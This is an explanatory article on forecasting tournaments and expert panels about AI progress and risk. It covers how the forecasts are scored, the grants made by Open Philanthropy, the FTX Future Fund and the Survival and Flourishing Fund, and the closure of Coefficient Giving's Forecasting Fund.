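# Philanthropically funded forecasting tournaments and expert panels on AI progress and risk

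## How forecasts are collected, combined and scored

In forecasting tournaments and expert panels on artificial intelligence (AI), groups of people assign numerical probabilities to future events, such as AI systems reaching some level of skill by a given date or causing mass death. Philanthropic funders have paid for much of this work since 2019. The largest is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a research nonprofit co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran most of the tournaments and panels.

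Numerical forecasts make it possible to see disagreements that verbal ones can hide. FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median among superforecasters, generalists who had been highly accurate in earlier tournaments, was 0.38%. In words, both groups might have called the risk "small but real". Whether anyone can tell which figure is more accurate depends on how organisers write the questions, choose the forecasters and score the answers.

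### Turning a worry into a question

A forecasting question needs an event, a deadline and a rule for deciding afterwards whether the event took place. Forecasters call that decision resolution. "AI might slip out of human control" can't be resolved because it has no deadline and no such rule. The XPT's extinction question covered AI causing either human extinction or a fall in the world's population below 5,000, by 2030, 2050 or 2100. FRI's studies also use a milder threshold called "catastrophe", in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

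Worries about politics or control take more work to turn into forecasting questions. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, asked each what future events would shift their estimate of the probability of extinction, and turned the replies into 75 questions. One fear was that governments would hand administration to AI systems and citizens would lose power over their own lives. The resulting question resolves "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of several things, including freezing assets in a way that affects at least 1% of the population for over a year, or keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. A system that shut out 4% of those citizens would miss the second threshold, although people who held the original fear would probably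 think it confirmed. Making a question this precise therefore loses some of its relevance to the original worry. It also takes a lot of interviewing and drafting, which McCaslin and colleagues name as the method's main drawback.

### Who answers, and for what reward

Tournament organisers recruit participants, ask them all the same questions and reward the most accurate with prizes or standing. The XPT also paid for persuasive written arguments. Organisers of an expert panel choose members for their knowledge of a subject, regardless of their forecasting record, and need not reward accuracy. The strength of a panel is that organisers can ask the same people the same questions year after year and track how their views change.

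Anyone can forecast on open platforms such as GJ Open. Its leaderboards rank people by how much more accurate they are than the crowd, according to GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. Users of open platforms generally choose which questions to answer, so two forecasts on the same site may come from largely different groups of people.

In a prediction market, people bet on an event instead of stating its probability. They trade contracts that pay, for example, one dollar if the event happens, so a price of 30 cents serves as a forecast of 30%. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) compares markets with polls, in which people state probabilities and the organisers combine them, and favours polls for questions about existential risk. Earlier research had found that polls tend to do better on questions that run for months or years, and polls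 also make it easier to identify skilled forecasters.

### The Brier score and calibration

The usual measure of a forecast, once the question resolves, is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and a forecast of 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it does not, they score 0.04 and 0.36. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. Someone who gives 50% on every question always scores 0.25. Some authors, including Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, use a version that runs from 0 to 2, so a published score is hard to interpret without knowing the scale.

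Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. A person who believes the chance is *q* but reports *p* should expect a score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). She controls only the first term, which is zero when she reports her true belief. If she believes 30%, reporting 30% gives an expected score of 0.21, reporting 50% gives 0.25, and reporting zero gives 0.30. If the gap were not squared, her best answer would be zero. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) calls a scoring rule "strictly proper" if reporting one's true belief uniquely gives the best expected score.

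Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, rain should fall on about 20% of the days to which a weather forecaster gives a 20% chance. A forecaster can easily be well calibrated but of little use. If it rains one day in five, a forecaster who says 20% every morning is perfectly calibrated and averages a Brier score of 0.16. An equally well-calibrated colleague who says 60% on a fifth of mornings and 10% on the others averages a better score, 0.12, because her forecasts help to separate wet days from dry ones.

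The Brier score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities, even when they differ tenfold. If an event happens, a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.998 and a forecast of 1% scores 0.980. Karger and colleagues therefore proposed a logarithmic rule for existential risk, under which the score is the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred. The two forecasts then score −6.9 and −4.6, and a forecast of zero scores minus infinity. They opposed penalizing underestimates of extinction risk more heavily than overestimates, as some scholars want, because it would reward exaggeration. Policymakers can apply their own aversion to disaster once they have an honest estimate.

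### What a median leaves out

A tournament produces dozens of forecasts for each question. FRI usually reports the median, the value with half the forecasts above it and half below, because outliers affect it less than the mean. If five people answer 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4%, 1% and 40%, the median is 0.4%, but the mean is 8.3%, nearly all of it due to the 40% answer.

The median would be the same if the person at 40% had said 4%. That may be desirable if she mistyped, but a government weighing expected deaths has reason to care about a minority who think disaster likely. The XPT had spreads of this kind. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares participants by how well they predicted other people's forecasts. Among superforecasters, the best fifth at that task put the probability of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4% and the worst fifth at 7%. Among experts,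 the corresponding figures were 1.1% and 32%.

Medians also depend on who takes part. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI was 0.38%, based on 88 people. Rose Hadshar, writing with FRI, reports a median of 0.225% on the same question among the 78 who later filled in a follow-up survey.

### Where superforecasters came from

Tetlock's earlier research had documented the limits of expert political judgement. In the early 2010s the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, funded a tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, entered with volunteers and called the exceptionally accurate ones "superforecasters". Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in the project, puts the number of questions needed to distinguish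 skill from lucky guessing at about 100.

Superforecasters have a good record, but it rests mainly on geopolitical and economic questions with short deadlines. Hadshar notes that there is limited evidence that it extends to technical subjects such as AI, to distant dates or to unprecedented events. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the published paper on the XPT, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also acknowledge limits to what skilled forecasters can do with rare or unprecedented events. Some of the superforecasters' advantage may come from effort. For *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) gave a survey of short-run questions to 17 superforecasters and more than a thousand members of the public. The superforecasters were the most accurate group on the main measure, but they also spent a median of 135 minutes on the survey, compared with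 41 for ordinary participants with the same kind of incentive.

### The trouble with rare and distant events

If AI has not caused human extinction by 2100, that outcome will provide little evidence about whether a 3% or a 0.38% forecast of extinction was more credible. The first forecast gave the outcome a probability of 0.97 and the second gave it 0.9962, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.97, where 1 would mean no evidence either way. An observer who initially found the two forecasts equally credible would end up giving 49.3% to the higher one and 50.7% to the lower. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the lower forecast would take about 112 independent outcomes of this sort, but only one can be observed. If extinction does happen, the evidence will favour the higher forecast by about 8 to 1, but few or no people will be left to record it.

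Rewards for accuracy also work poorly when outcomes are distant or catastrophic. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the XPT, raises the possibility that people used to competing for accuracy will lower their estimates of extinction risk, since nobody could collect a prize after the world ends. The XPT's organisers tied most of the prize money to persuasive arguments, forecasts of intermediate events such as a small pandemic, and predictions of other participants' answers. Distant outcomes also delay feedback, and Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock cite earlier work by Tetlock in which forecasters who received slow feedback made stronger forecasts, driven more by their theories.

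A forecaster normally starts from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate, as insurers do for car accidents. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that no reference class is clearly correct for extinction by AI, so analysts choose one by intuition. Tetlock himself has observed that a Greek exit from the euro could look unique or like an instance of something broader, depending on who was describing it. This is a strong objection to treating 3% or 0.38% as a measured risk, but a weaker one to using the gap between them to find out what two groups disagree about.

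### Short-run questions as proxies

When a question will take too long to resolve, forecasters can instead be asked shorter-run questions that should bear on it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock want indicators that correlate strongly with the distant outcome and weakly with each other, so that each adds information. Resolved questions can also show who forecasts well. Outcomes are now known for 38 of the XPT's 172 questions, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* uses them to examine how short-run accuracy relates to views on long-run risk. Both uses rely on a connection between short-run and long-run questions that short-run results alone cannot establish.

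A conditional forecast is a probability given on the assumption that some other event happens or some policy is adopted. It makes people state how they think the two are linked. In an invented example from the 2022 report, the chance of world economic growth above 15% a year by 2045 is 45% if AI becomes strong at software engineering by 2030, and 10% if it does not. If the condition is instead a Red Sox victory in the World Series, the question is useless because the chance is 15% whether or not the team wins.

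Researchers call a question a crux if its answer would bring two disagreeing parties' forecasts closer together. The related measure for a single forecaster is value of information, which is how far she expects the answer to shift her belief, weighted by how likely each answer is. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of extinction at 1% and the probability of some warning event at 10%, and would raise her extinction forecast to 5.5% if the event happened. To be consistent, she must lower it to 0.5% if the event doesn't happen, since 10% of 5.5 plus 90% of 0.5 equals 1. If she instead gave the event a one-in-a-million chance, the answer would shift her forecast very little on average, even if a "yes" would shift it a lot.

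McCaslin and colleagues had eight superforecasters rate questions in this way. Questions from the interviews that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative about extinction as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Even the most informative question, on whether AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, reached only 6.34% of the maximum possible value. The best of the popular questions reached 0.28%. The sample was small, and the ratings reflect how forecasters expect to change their minds, which may differ from how they actually do.

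Conditional forecasts can also mislead anyone who wants policy advice from them. Forecasters might predict more Covid deaths if a government mandates masks than if it does not, even if they all believe that masks save lives, because they expect mandates where the epidemic is worst. Karger, Monrad and colleagues avoid this problem by asking what would happen if the government imposed the policy immediately, with everything else held equal, and comparing the answer with a baseline forecast.

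### Forecasting the forecasters

The other substitute is to score people on how well they predict another group's forecasts, which are available immediately. These predictions are called intersubjective forecasts. For XPT questions with dates after 2030, FRI used a version called reciprocal scoring. In its basic design, organisers split accurate forecasters into separate teams and ask each person to predict the other team's median, with larger prizes for closer predictions. Using the median again limits the effect of a few extreme answers.

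Rewarding players only for matching one another may not produce honest estimates, since all three could write "zero" and win without doing any research. In theory, if everyone knows that at least one player will do the research in good faith, and expects serious research to converge on one answer, then doing the research is the only way to match her. Karger and colleagues also model a forecaster who cares partly about the truth and partly about the prize. Her best report is a weighted average of her own estimate and her guess at what the others will say. These are the same if she thinks the others are as unbiased as she is, so she reports her real view, but if she thinks they are biased, the prize gives her a reason to move her report towards their error. The proposed remedy is to recruit people whose records make bias unlikely, which works less well on a subject where each camp suspects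 the other's judgement and neither has a relevant record.

The main test of reciprocal scoring was a randomised experiment in June 2021. After exclusions, 1,284 online participants forecast quantities such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices for the end of that month. One group could win money for Brier accuracy, another for matching the forecasts of a superforecaster panel (reciprocal scoring), and a third only by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were statistically indistinguishable, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of each person's estimates, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly but significantly worse than the Brier group.

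That is decent evidence that people try as hard when their target is other forecasters, but weaker support for using the method on the year 2100, because every question resolved within four weeks. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) adds that participants were predicting a fixed expert panel, not a rival team doing the same task, so the experiment was closer to a related technique, proxy scoring, than to reciprocal scoring. Hadshar reports that skill at predicting other forecasters correlates with short-range accuracy, but whether it correlates with long-range accuracy is unknown. She also gives a reason to doubt that high reciprocal scores in the XPT reflected better judgement: superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting fellow superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members had spent much time discussing forecasts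 with one another.

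## Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants and the closure of its fund

Open Philanthropy's 2025 summary page, *Forecasting*, lists 31 grants worth more than $44 million. About $35.8 million of that, roughly four-fifths, went to FRI, a laboratory at the University of Maryland and the open forecasting platform Metaculus. An earlier version of the page, from about the start of 2024, listed 22 grants worth more than $26 million.

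Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, publishes exact amounts and dates for its forecasting grants, but its list does not include the two largest awards to Metaculus. Those appear in a separate list of five Open Philanthropy grants to Metaculus.

### Grants before the programme had a team

Open Philanthropy traces its forecasting grants back to 2015, but for most of the years since then it had no staff dedicated to them. Luke Muehlhauser's AI governance team handled the grants, according to *New Grantmaking Program* (Tereick, 2024). Two of the early grants paid for forecasts about AI.

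The first was $100,000 to Metaculus for an AI forecasting tournament, almost certainly in July 2019. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus* reproduces the description of a later Metaculus grant, which mentions support in that month, and the other four Metaculus grants are all too recent to be that support. In March 2021 Open Philanthropy signed a $121,124 contract with Hypermind, a forecasting company, to work with Metaculus on a tournament about AI development. Participants would forecast hardware and supercomputing, benchmark performance, research trends, and economic and financial effects, according to Longterm Wiki's *Hypermind*.

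Open Philanthropy later made much larger grants for forecasting in general. In September 2021 it gave the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS), at the University of Maryland, $7,993,780 over two years. The grant supported a project led by Adam Russell on two forecasting platforms that would help answer policymakers' questions. A reader quoted that description in a comment on the forum copy of Tereick's announcement, *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* (2024). One of the platforms was INFER. No recipient got a larger award before 2025, and no other large grant was aimed so directly at government users.

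A month later the University of Pennsylvania received $275,000 so that Tetlock could plan a forecasting tournament. The XPT opened eight months later. In December 2022, FRI, where Tetlock is chief scientist, received two grants totaling $6,305,675 over three years. Open Philanthropy said the grants were meant to advance the science of forecasting in order to improve public policy and reduce existential risk. FRI would build a new forecasting platform and run experiments comparing forecasting techniques.

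Open Philanthropy gave Metaculus $5.5 million in May 2022, $3 million in 2023 and $2.75 million in April 2024 to develop its platform. The description of the 2022 grant listed Open Philanthropy and its grantees first among those who would gain better planning tools for problems such as extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens. Open Philanthropy justified the 2023 grant similarly, as a way to get more accurate and better-calibrated forecasts on AI and biosecurity.

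Open Philanthropy also gave FRI a $75,000 prize for the published write-up of the XPT, $60,000 for an analysis of accuracy in large forecasting competitions, and $150,000 for a project that brought together forecasters who disagreed about AI. It made three grants to Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of Tetlock's earlier research project: $231,000 for a forecasting review on power-seeking AI (systems that try to gain control over people or resources), $150,000 for forecasts of H5N1 bird flu, and $75,500 for forecasts of Covid.

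### A focus area of its own

On 19 February 2024, Benjamin Tereick announced that forecasting had become an official focus area, with a budget and staff separate from AI governance. He had joined in August 2023 to lead it, after working on forecasts of existential risk at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford. Javier Prieto moved over from Muehlhauser's team, and he and Tereick were the only full-time staff. Open Philanthropy has dated the launch to both 2023 and 2024 in different versions of its summary page, probably because Tereick arrived months before the announcement.

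Tereick said the main goal was to improve high-stakes decisions. He was excited about projects that would persuade relevant decision-makers to use forecasting, and about projects that would produce accurate forecasts on questions that could plausibly change their decisions.

He said he did not know which projects were most promising and expected to fund a variety. He also promised to keep supporting forecasting research and the forecasting community, because he considered both necessary for useful forecasts. The team also ran Open Philanthropy's internal forecasting and provided forecasts to its staff. Within days, several forum readers asked whether forecasting deserved charitable money at all.

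Open Philanthropy's stated priorities shifted after the launch. The earlier summary page described the aim as improving crucial decisions by supporting people and organisations in the forecasting community. By 2025 the aim was to produce good forecasts on high-stakes questions and to "ensure those forecasts reach decision-makers". The later page also put more emphasis on global catastrophic risks and added an interest in AI tools that make predictions better or cheaper.

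Open Philanthropy's grants changed less than the language it used to describe them. The largest by far was another award to FRI in February 2025, of $10,080,000 over three years. According to Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute*, it covers methods for forecasting existential risk, estimates of such risks and a search for early warning signals, and its stated aims include making forecasting more relevant to high-stakes policy. Sage, a small software developer, received $550,000 for forecasting software tools, including Fatebook, where people record their own predictions. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, received $356,000 to automate the writing of forecasting questions. Open Philanthropy considered question-writing a key bottleneck to wider adoption, according to Longterm Wiki's *FutureSearch*.

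The clearest example of an adoption grant was a small one: Open Philanthropy gave the Swift Centre, a British forecasting organisation, $200,000 to run a series of workshops for UK policymakers. Most of the remaining funding went to research, platforms and software. This was consistent with what Tereick had announced, since he had argued that such work had to come first, but it left the adoption half of the programme largely to grantees.

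The table below lists the main awards with known dates. The amounts and dates come mostly from Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, but those for the small 2024 Sage contract come from Longterm Wiki's *Sage*. The last column gives the budget or focus area that the funder assigned to each award.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Metaculus | $100,000 | AI forecasting tournament | Forecasting |
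| March 2021 | Hypermind | $121,124 | AI forecasting tournament with Metaculus | AI risk |
| August 2021 | UC Berkeley | $53,983 | Course development by Jacob Steinhardt | Forecasting |
| September 2021 | ARLIS, University of Maryland | $7,993,780 | Two forecasting platforms for policymakers' questions | Forecasting |
| October 2021 | University of Pennsylvania | $275,000 | Tournament planning by Tetlock | Forecasting |
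| May 2022 | Metaculus | $5,500,000 | Platform development | Forecasting |
| December 2022 | FRI | $6,305,675 | Science of forecasting | Forecasting |
| 2023 | Metaculus | $3,000,000 | Platform development | Forecasting |
| November 2023 | FRI | $60,000 | Analysis of past forecasts | Forecasting |
| April 2024 | Metaculus | $2,750,000 | Platform development | Forecasting |
| April 2024 | FRI | $125,000 | Forecasts of "red-line" AI evaluations | AI risk |
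| May 2024 | Sage | $550,000 | Forecasting software | Forecasting |
| October 2024 | FRI | $358,850 | Forecasts of "tripwire" AI evaluations | AI risk |
| November 2024 | Sage | $7,275 | Questions on AI progress in 2025 | Forecasting |
| December 2024 | Centre for Economic Policy Research | $125,210 | Macroeconomic effects of cash transfers | Global health |
| February 2025 | FRI | $10,080,000 | General support | Forecasting |
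| May 2025 | FutureSearch | $356,000 | Automated question-writing | Forecasting |

The two awards dated 2025 total about $10.4 million, which is a minimum for the year because the funder's summary pages give only running totals. Nearly all of that amount is the FRI award, which pays for three years of work.

### Money for questions about AI

Grants specifically for forecasting AI progress or AI risk total about $2.2 million, compared with about $35.7 million in general awards to FRI, Metaculus and ARLIS. The $2.2 million is a minimum for AI forecasting, because the largest grants covered both AI and forecasting in general, and the records do not show the exact split.

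About half of the $2.2 million was a single grant of $1,071,000 over two years, which Open Philanthropy gave FRI to create a panel of AI experts who would forecast AI capabilities, adoption and economic effects. The grant's description matches the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that FRI began in 2025. The money came from Open Philanthropy's budget for risks from advanced AI, although its forecasting programme already existed when the panel started.

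The same AI budget funded two smaller FRI projects on red lines and tripwires, which are tests meant to show that an AI system has reached a dangerous level of capability. FRI was to define these tests precisely and forecast their results. The red-line project was to last three months, and Good Ventures recorded that its $125,000 came from a funding stream for studying the real-world effects of large language models (LLMs). The tripwire project followed six months later.

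About $1.2 million more went to testing or building AI systems that make forecasts, not necessarily about AI. Metaculus received $532,400 for a series of tournaments that Open Philanthropy described as comparing LLMs with humans. FRI received $100,000 to develop a forecasting benchmark for LLMs with Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory, according to Open Philanthropy. Both grants came from a wider call for ways to test AI agents on consequential tasks, and the AI budget funded them. The company Mantic received $610,000 from the forecasting budget to improve LLM forecasting and apply it to AI governance.

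These figures leave out research groups that study AI trends without running tournaments or expert panels. The main one is Epoch AI, which received a two-year grant of $4,132,488 in February 2025, also from the AI budget, according to Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI*. That is more than the grants for forecasts about AI and for AI forecasters combined.

The amount spent on AI questions must be higher than the minimum. FRI's general grants supported work on existential risk, which heavily involves AI, and grants also paid to develop the Metaculus platform, which hosts AI questions. Still, Open Philanthropy had two routes for funding AI forecasts well before it closed one of them, and the expert panel, the tripwire project and the LLM tournaments never depended on the forecasting budget.

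### The last request for proposals

In late 2025 the forecasting team planned to spend most of its grantmaking time on one open call. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, written mainly by Tereick and Prieto, sought projects on "AI for forecasting" and "AI for sound reasoning". Coefficient Giving planned to award $8–10 million, with typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million for projects lasting six months to two years. The planned awards would have been about a fifth of the total for all forecasting grants in the 2025 count.

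Tereick and Prieto wanted AI systems for judgmental forecasting, which deals with questions that have too little past data for a statistical model to answer, such as the chance of nuclear war. Weather forecasting does not qualify because it relies on large structured datasets. Applicants could propose systems that answer forecasting questions directly, build explicit quantitative models, draft scenarios, or write and resolve questions in bulk to train other systems.

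They also wanted software to help turn a decision-maker's worries into usable numbers. One suggested tool would break a question such as "What will be the overall effect of X?" into measurable parts, much as McCaslin and colleagues had done by hand with long interviews. Another would write out the reasoning behind a forecast, because a record of accuracy is often not enough to convince decision-makers.

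The call was unusually specific about what makes a forecast relevant. If a candidate's chance of winning an important election moves from 45% to 60%, most individual actors still have no clear reason to change policy. Tereick and Prieto preferred conditional forecasts, such as emissions if a government adopts a particular carbon tax, or detailed sets of forecasts, such as hurricane incidence by region. By that standard, many popular questions on open platforms would have little relevance, even if the forecasts were accurate.

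Tereick and Prieto were less sure of the reasoning half of the call and expected to fund fewer projects in it. This half covered tests of whether AI models are truthful, express suitable confidence, give consistent answers when a question is reworded, and avoid flattering their users. Possible products included fact-checkers and a program that would read an argument between two people and suggest bets they could make.

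Tereick and Prieto justified the turn to software mainly by cost and speed. They expected AI forecasters to match or beat the best superforecasters soon, possibly before 2030, which would make forecasts far cheaper. They also expected officials and company executives to face major decisions about AI under severe time pressure, with a real chance of catastrophic mistakes. One objection was that better forecasting tools might speed up AI development in general, for instance by generating useful training data. They thought the benefits were more likely to outweigh this harm, given the modest sums and the focus on particular tasks.

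Reviewers would judge each proposal on its chance of success and its possible effect on high-stakes decisions. Experience with senior decision-makers, or proof that they wanted the product, would strengthen an application, but applicants could succeed without either. This was fairly lenient for a programme that had made adoption a main goal, probably because the team wanted technical applicants from outside the field, including people who had never worked on catastrophic risk.

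### The closure

Coefficient Giving originally promised to accept applications to the call until at least 30 January 2026. It later moved the deadline to 6 February and closed the call the next day. On 25 February, it announced that it was winding down the programme, which it now called the Forecasting Fund. It said it would still evaluate the proposals it had received but expected to fund fewer projects than originally announced.

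The fund closed on 30 March 2026. In its closing statement, Coefficient Giving said it would continue to make "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. It also said that its grantmakers still use forecasting internally, often to predict the outcomes of grants. The fund's page will stay online as a record until the end of 2026.

Coefficient Giving gave no reason in either notice and does not appear to have published one elsewhere. A general shortage of money is an unlikely explanation. On 12 March, between the two notices, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported that the organisation had directed more than $1 billion in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, and intended to grow again (Berger 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). The funder may have been disappointed with the results, wanted the staff elsewhere, or decided that forecasting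 works better within other programmes than as its own, but no public evidence shows which. The timing suggests that the decision came late, since a funder that had planned to close the fund would have had little reason to invite $8–10 million worth of proposals a few months earlier.

It is also unclear how much money remains for forecasting. Coefficient Giving does not appear to have announced any forecasting grants since 30 March, or to have said how many of the proposals it eventually funded. CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a university notice from 19 March, listed forecasting and "AI for epistemics" among the subjects of a separate Coefficient Giving call for courses, fellowships and events. This is weak evidence of continued interest, because the notice predates the closure and the call covers many other subjects.

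The change probably affects AI forecasting least, because LEAP and several other AI projects already had money from the AI side of the organisation, and FRI's general grant of February 2025 should run until about early 2028. General-purpose platforms and research into forecasting methods are at greater risk of losing funding. A proposal for a better way to score long-range forecasts presumably now has to compete with other work on AI, and a platform that also covers elections, epidemics and wars has no obvious fund to apply to.

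## Other philanthropic funders of forecasting

Outside Open Philanthropy, the largest traceable sums come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which has recommended about $4 million for forecasting platforms, tools and teams since 2020. For part of 2022, the FTX Future Fund seemed able to give far more, until FTX went bankrupt.

### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund belonged to the charitable foundation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. It opened in February 2022, and by mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. About $8 million of that, in 21 awards, went to "epistemic institutions", the category that best fits forecasting. The category also included other work, so $8 million is a rough ceiling on what forecasting had received by then. Nine of the awards came through an open call that drew more than 1,700 applications, and the other twelve came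 from "regrantors", outsiders whom the fund had given budgets to spend.

The Future Fund backed Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions that any user can write. In its application, Manifold proposed prediction markets for charity. Users would bet in the site's currency and send their winnings to a charity from a set list, and Manifold would turn those winnings into real donations at face value. Because the money would never return to the users, Manifold thought it could offer real stakes without breaking financial regulations. It wanted the Future Fund to match the donations.

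The fund also supported a tournament that Metaculus ran with Our World in Data, an online library of statistics. Participants forecast 30 measures, including carbon dioxide emissions, supercomputer performance and nuclear stockpiles, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 years ahead.

### A prize for changing the fund's mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could persuade it to change its views on AI. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, thought it quite possible that their concern with AI was "a misguided sideshow", or that they should care about it even more. Either discovery would change how they spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

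The contest concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the fund defined roughly as AI able to do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or to transform the world as much as such AI would. The probabilities came from Nick Beckstead, who led the fund and said he would accept a bet on either side at those odds.

| Proposition | Stated probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
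|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humans lose control of it and go extinct or lose most of their future potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | not offered |

Beckstead reached the dates by blending several rough models. He believed computers would eventually do whatever brains can do, but he was extremely unsure how much computing power that would take. He expected hardware and algorithms to keep improving for some decades but was less confident about later ones, so he gave each year near the start of the period about twice the weight of a year near 2100. His figures are consistent with each other, since a yearly chance that starts at 1.04% and falls steadily to half of that by 2100 adds up to 60% over the whole period and 19.6% by 2043.

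The same curve gives about a 41% chance of AGI by 2070. Multiplying that by 15% gives roughly a 6% chance of a catastrophe of this kind, about twice the median AI expert's estimate for extinction by AI in the XPT, which was running at the time. The two figures are only roughly comparable because Beckstead also counted outcomes in which people survive but have a much poorer future.

The thresholds favoured sceptics. Moving someone from 15% to 3% divides the odds by about 6, while moving them from 15% to 75% multiplies the odds by 17. An entrant who thought the danger was exaggerated could therefore win $1.5 million with a much weaker argument than one who thought it was understated. The 2043 question and the $500,000 prizes also favoured sceptics, but less strongly. Beckstead and colleagues wanted large shifts because these would have clearer consequences for their grants and be easier to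 recognise.

They also offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of the questions, $200,000 for a standard critique of the fund's position, and at least six prizes of $15,000 or $50,000. All the prizes depended on persuading the judges, who were the fund's own staff, rather than on what AI eventually did. Beckstead and colleagues acknowledged the worry that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on a cause might not admit it was a mistake.

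As a safeguard, the fund planned a second panel of superforecasters chosen by Good Judgment Inc., who would independently read some of the most popular or most nominated entries. If these judges thought the fund had wrongly refused someone one of the large prizes, it would pay that person at least $200,000, for up to one entrant on each of the three questions. The judges could also recommend extra awards at the lower levels. The fund wanted them as a "lay jury" of calibrated and impartial people, and did not claim that superforecasters could forecast decades ahead. Their record supports this role better than the more ambitious one they had in the XPT.

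The contest was due to close on 23 December, but FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The Future Fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead, writing in a personal capacity, told entrants that payment now seemed very unlikely. Some had already put in a lot of work. EA Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022) lists, for example, a 47-minute read by T. D. Pilditch, posted ten days before the filing. Open Philanthropy later ran its own contest and accepted anything posted after 23 September, the day the Future Fund announced its prize, so entrants could resubmit their work. No one learned whether the offer of $1.5 million would have produced a better argument, or whether the superforecasters would have overruled the fund.

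Other recipients with unpaid promises had no such second chance. They might have to queue with FTX's other creditors, and forum users disagreed over whether the prize deserved rescue ahead of them. Manifold did find money elsewhere. In the first half of 2023, SFF recommended $1,241,000 for it, more than three times its award a year earlier. SFF may have meant this to fill the gap, although its records describe it only as general support.

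### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

SFF mostly directs money from other donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Changing groups of independent assessors review applications and recommend grants, which the donors then fund. The table totals the grants recommended for organisations that collect forecasts, build tools for forecasters or employ forecasters.

| Recipient | Recommended grants | Total |
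|---|---|---|
| Manifold | $343,000 (2022), $1,241,000 (2023) | $1,584,000 |
| Metaculus | $750,000 (2025) | $750,000 |
| Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute | $200,000 (2020), $461,000 (2022), $62,000 (2024) | $723,000 |
| Sage | $170,000 (2025), $298,000 (2026) | $468,000 |
| Social Science Prediction Platform | $346,000 (2022) | $346,000 |
| Sentinel | $131,000 (2024) | $131,000 |

SFF's forecasting awards up to 2025 come to only about 2.4% of the $152 million it had organised by then, a total taken from Longterm Wiki's copy of SFF's website.

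SFF has put more money into groups that publish their own research on the future of AI. AI Impacts, best known for surveying AI researchers about when they expect various milestones, has received about $1.7 million since 2019. The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of AI development, has received $3.3 million since 2024, not counting $500,000 that depended on its raising money elsewhere. Neither runs a platform where outsiders compete to make accurate forecasts, so the table leaves out their grants.

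### Tools and small grants

The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) develops Squiggle, a programming language for making estimates. A user who thinks a project will need between 5 and 20 people types "5 to 20". Squiggle treats that as a range with a 90% chance of containing the answer and carries the uncertainty through any later arithmetic, so multiplying the number of people by an uncertain salary gives a spread of possible costs.

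Squiggle serves a different purpose from a platform like Metaculus, which needs many forecasters, a shared list of questions and staff to resolve them, and becomes more useful as more people join. One analyst can use Squiggle alone, on a question nobody else is asking, without waiting for an outcome. But without an outcome, the analyst's accuracy can't be scored. SFF gave QURI general support, so the grants do not show how much QURI spent on Squiggle.

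The Long-Term Future Fund works on a smaller scale, mainly supporting individuals and young projects concerned with existential risk. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues report in *December 2021* that it paid $2,081,577 to 34 recipients in the second half of that year, an average of about $61,000. Open Philanthropy's 2022 grant to Metaculus was 90 times that average. A grant of the average size can pay for one person to work for some months on an idea that may fail, but not for running a platform for several years.

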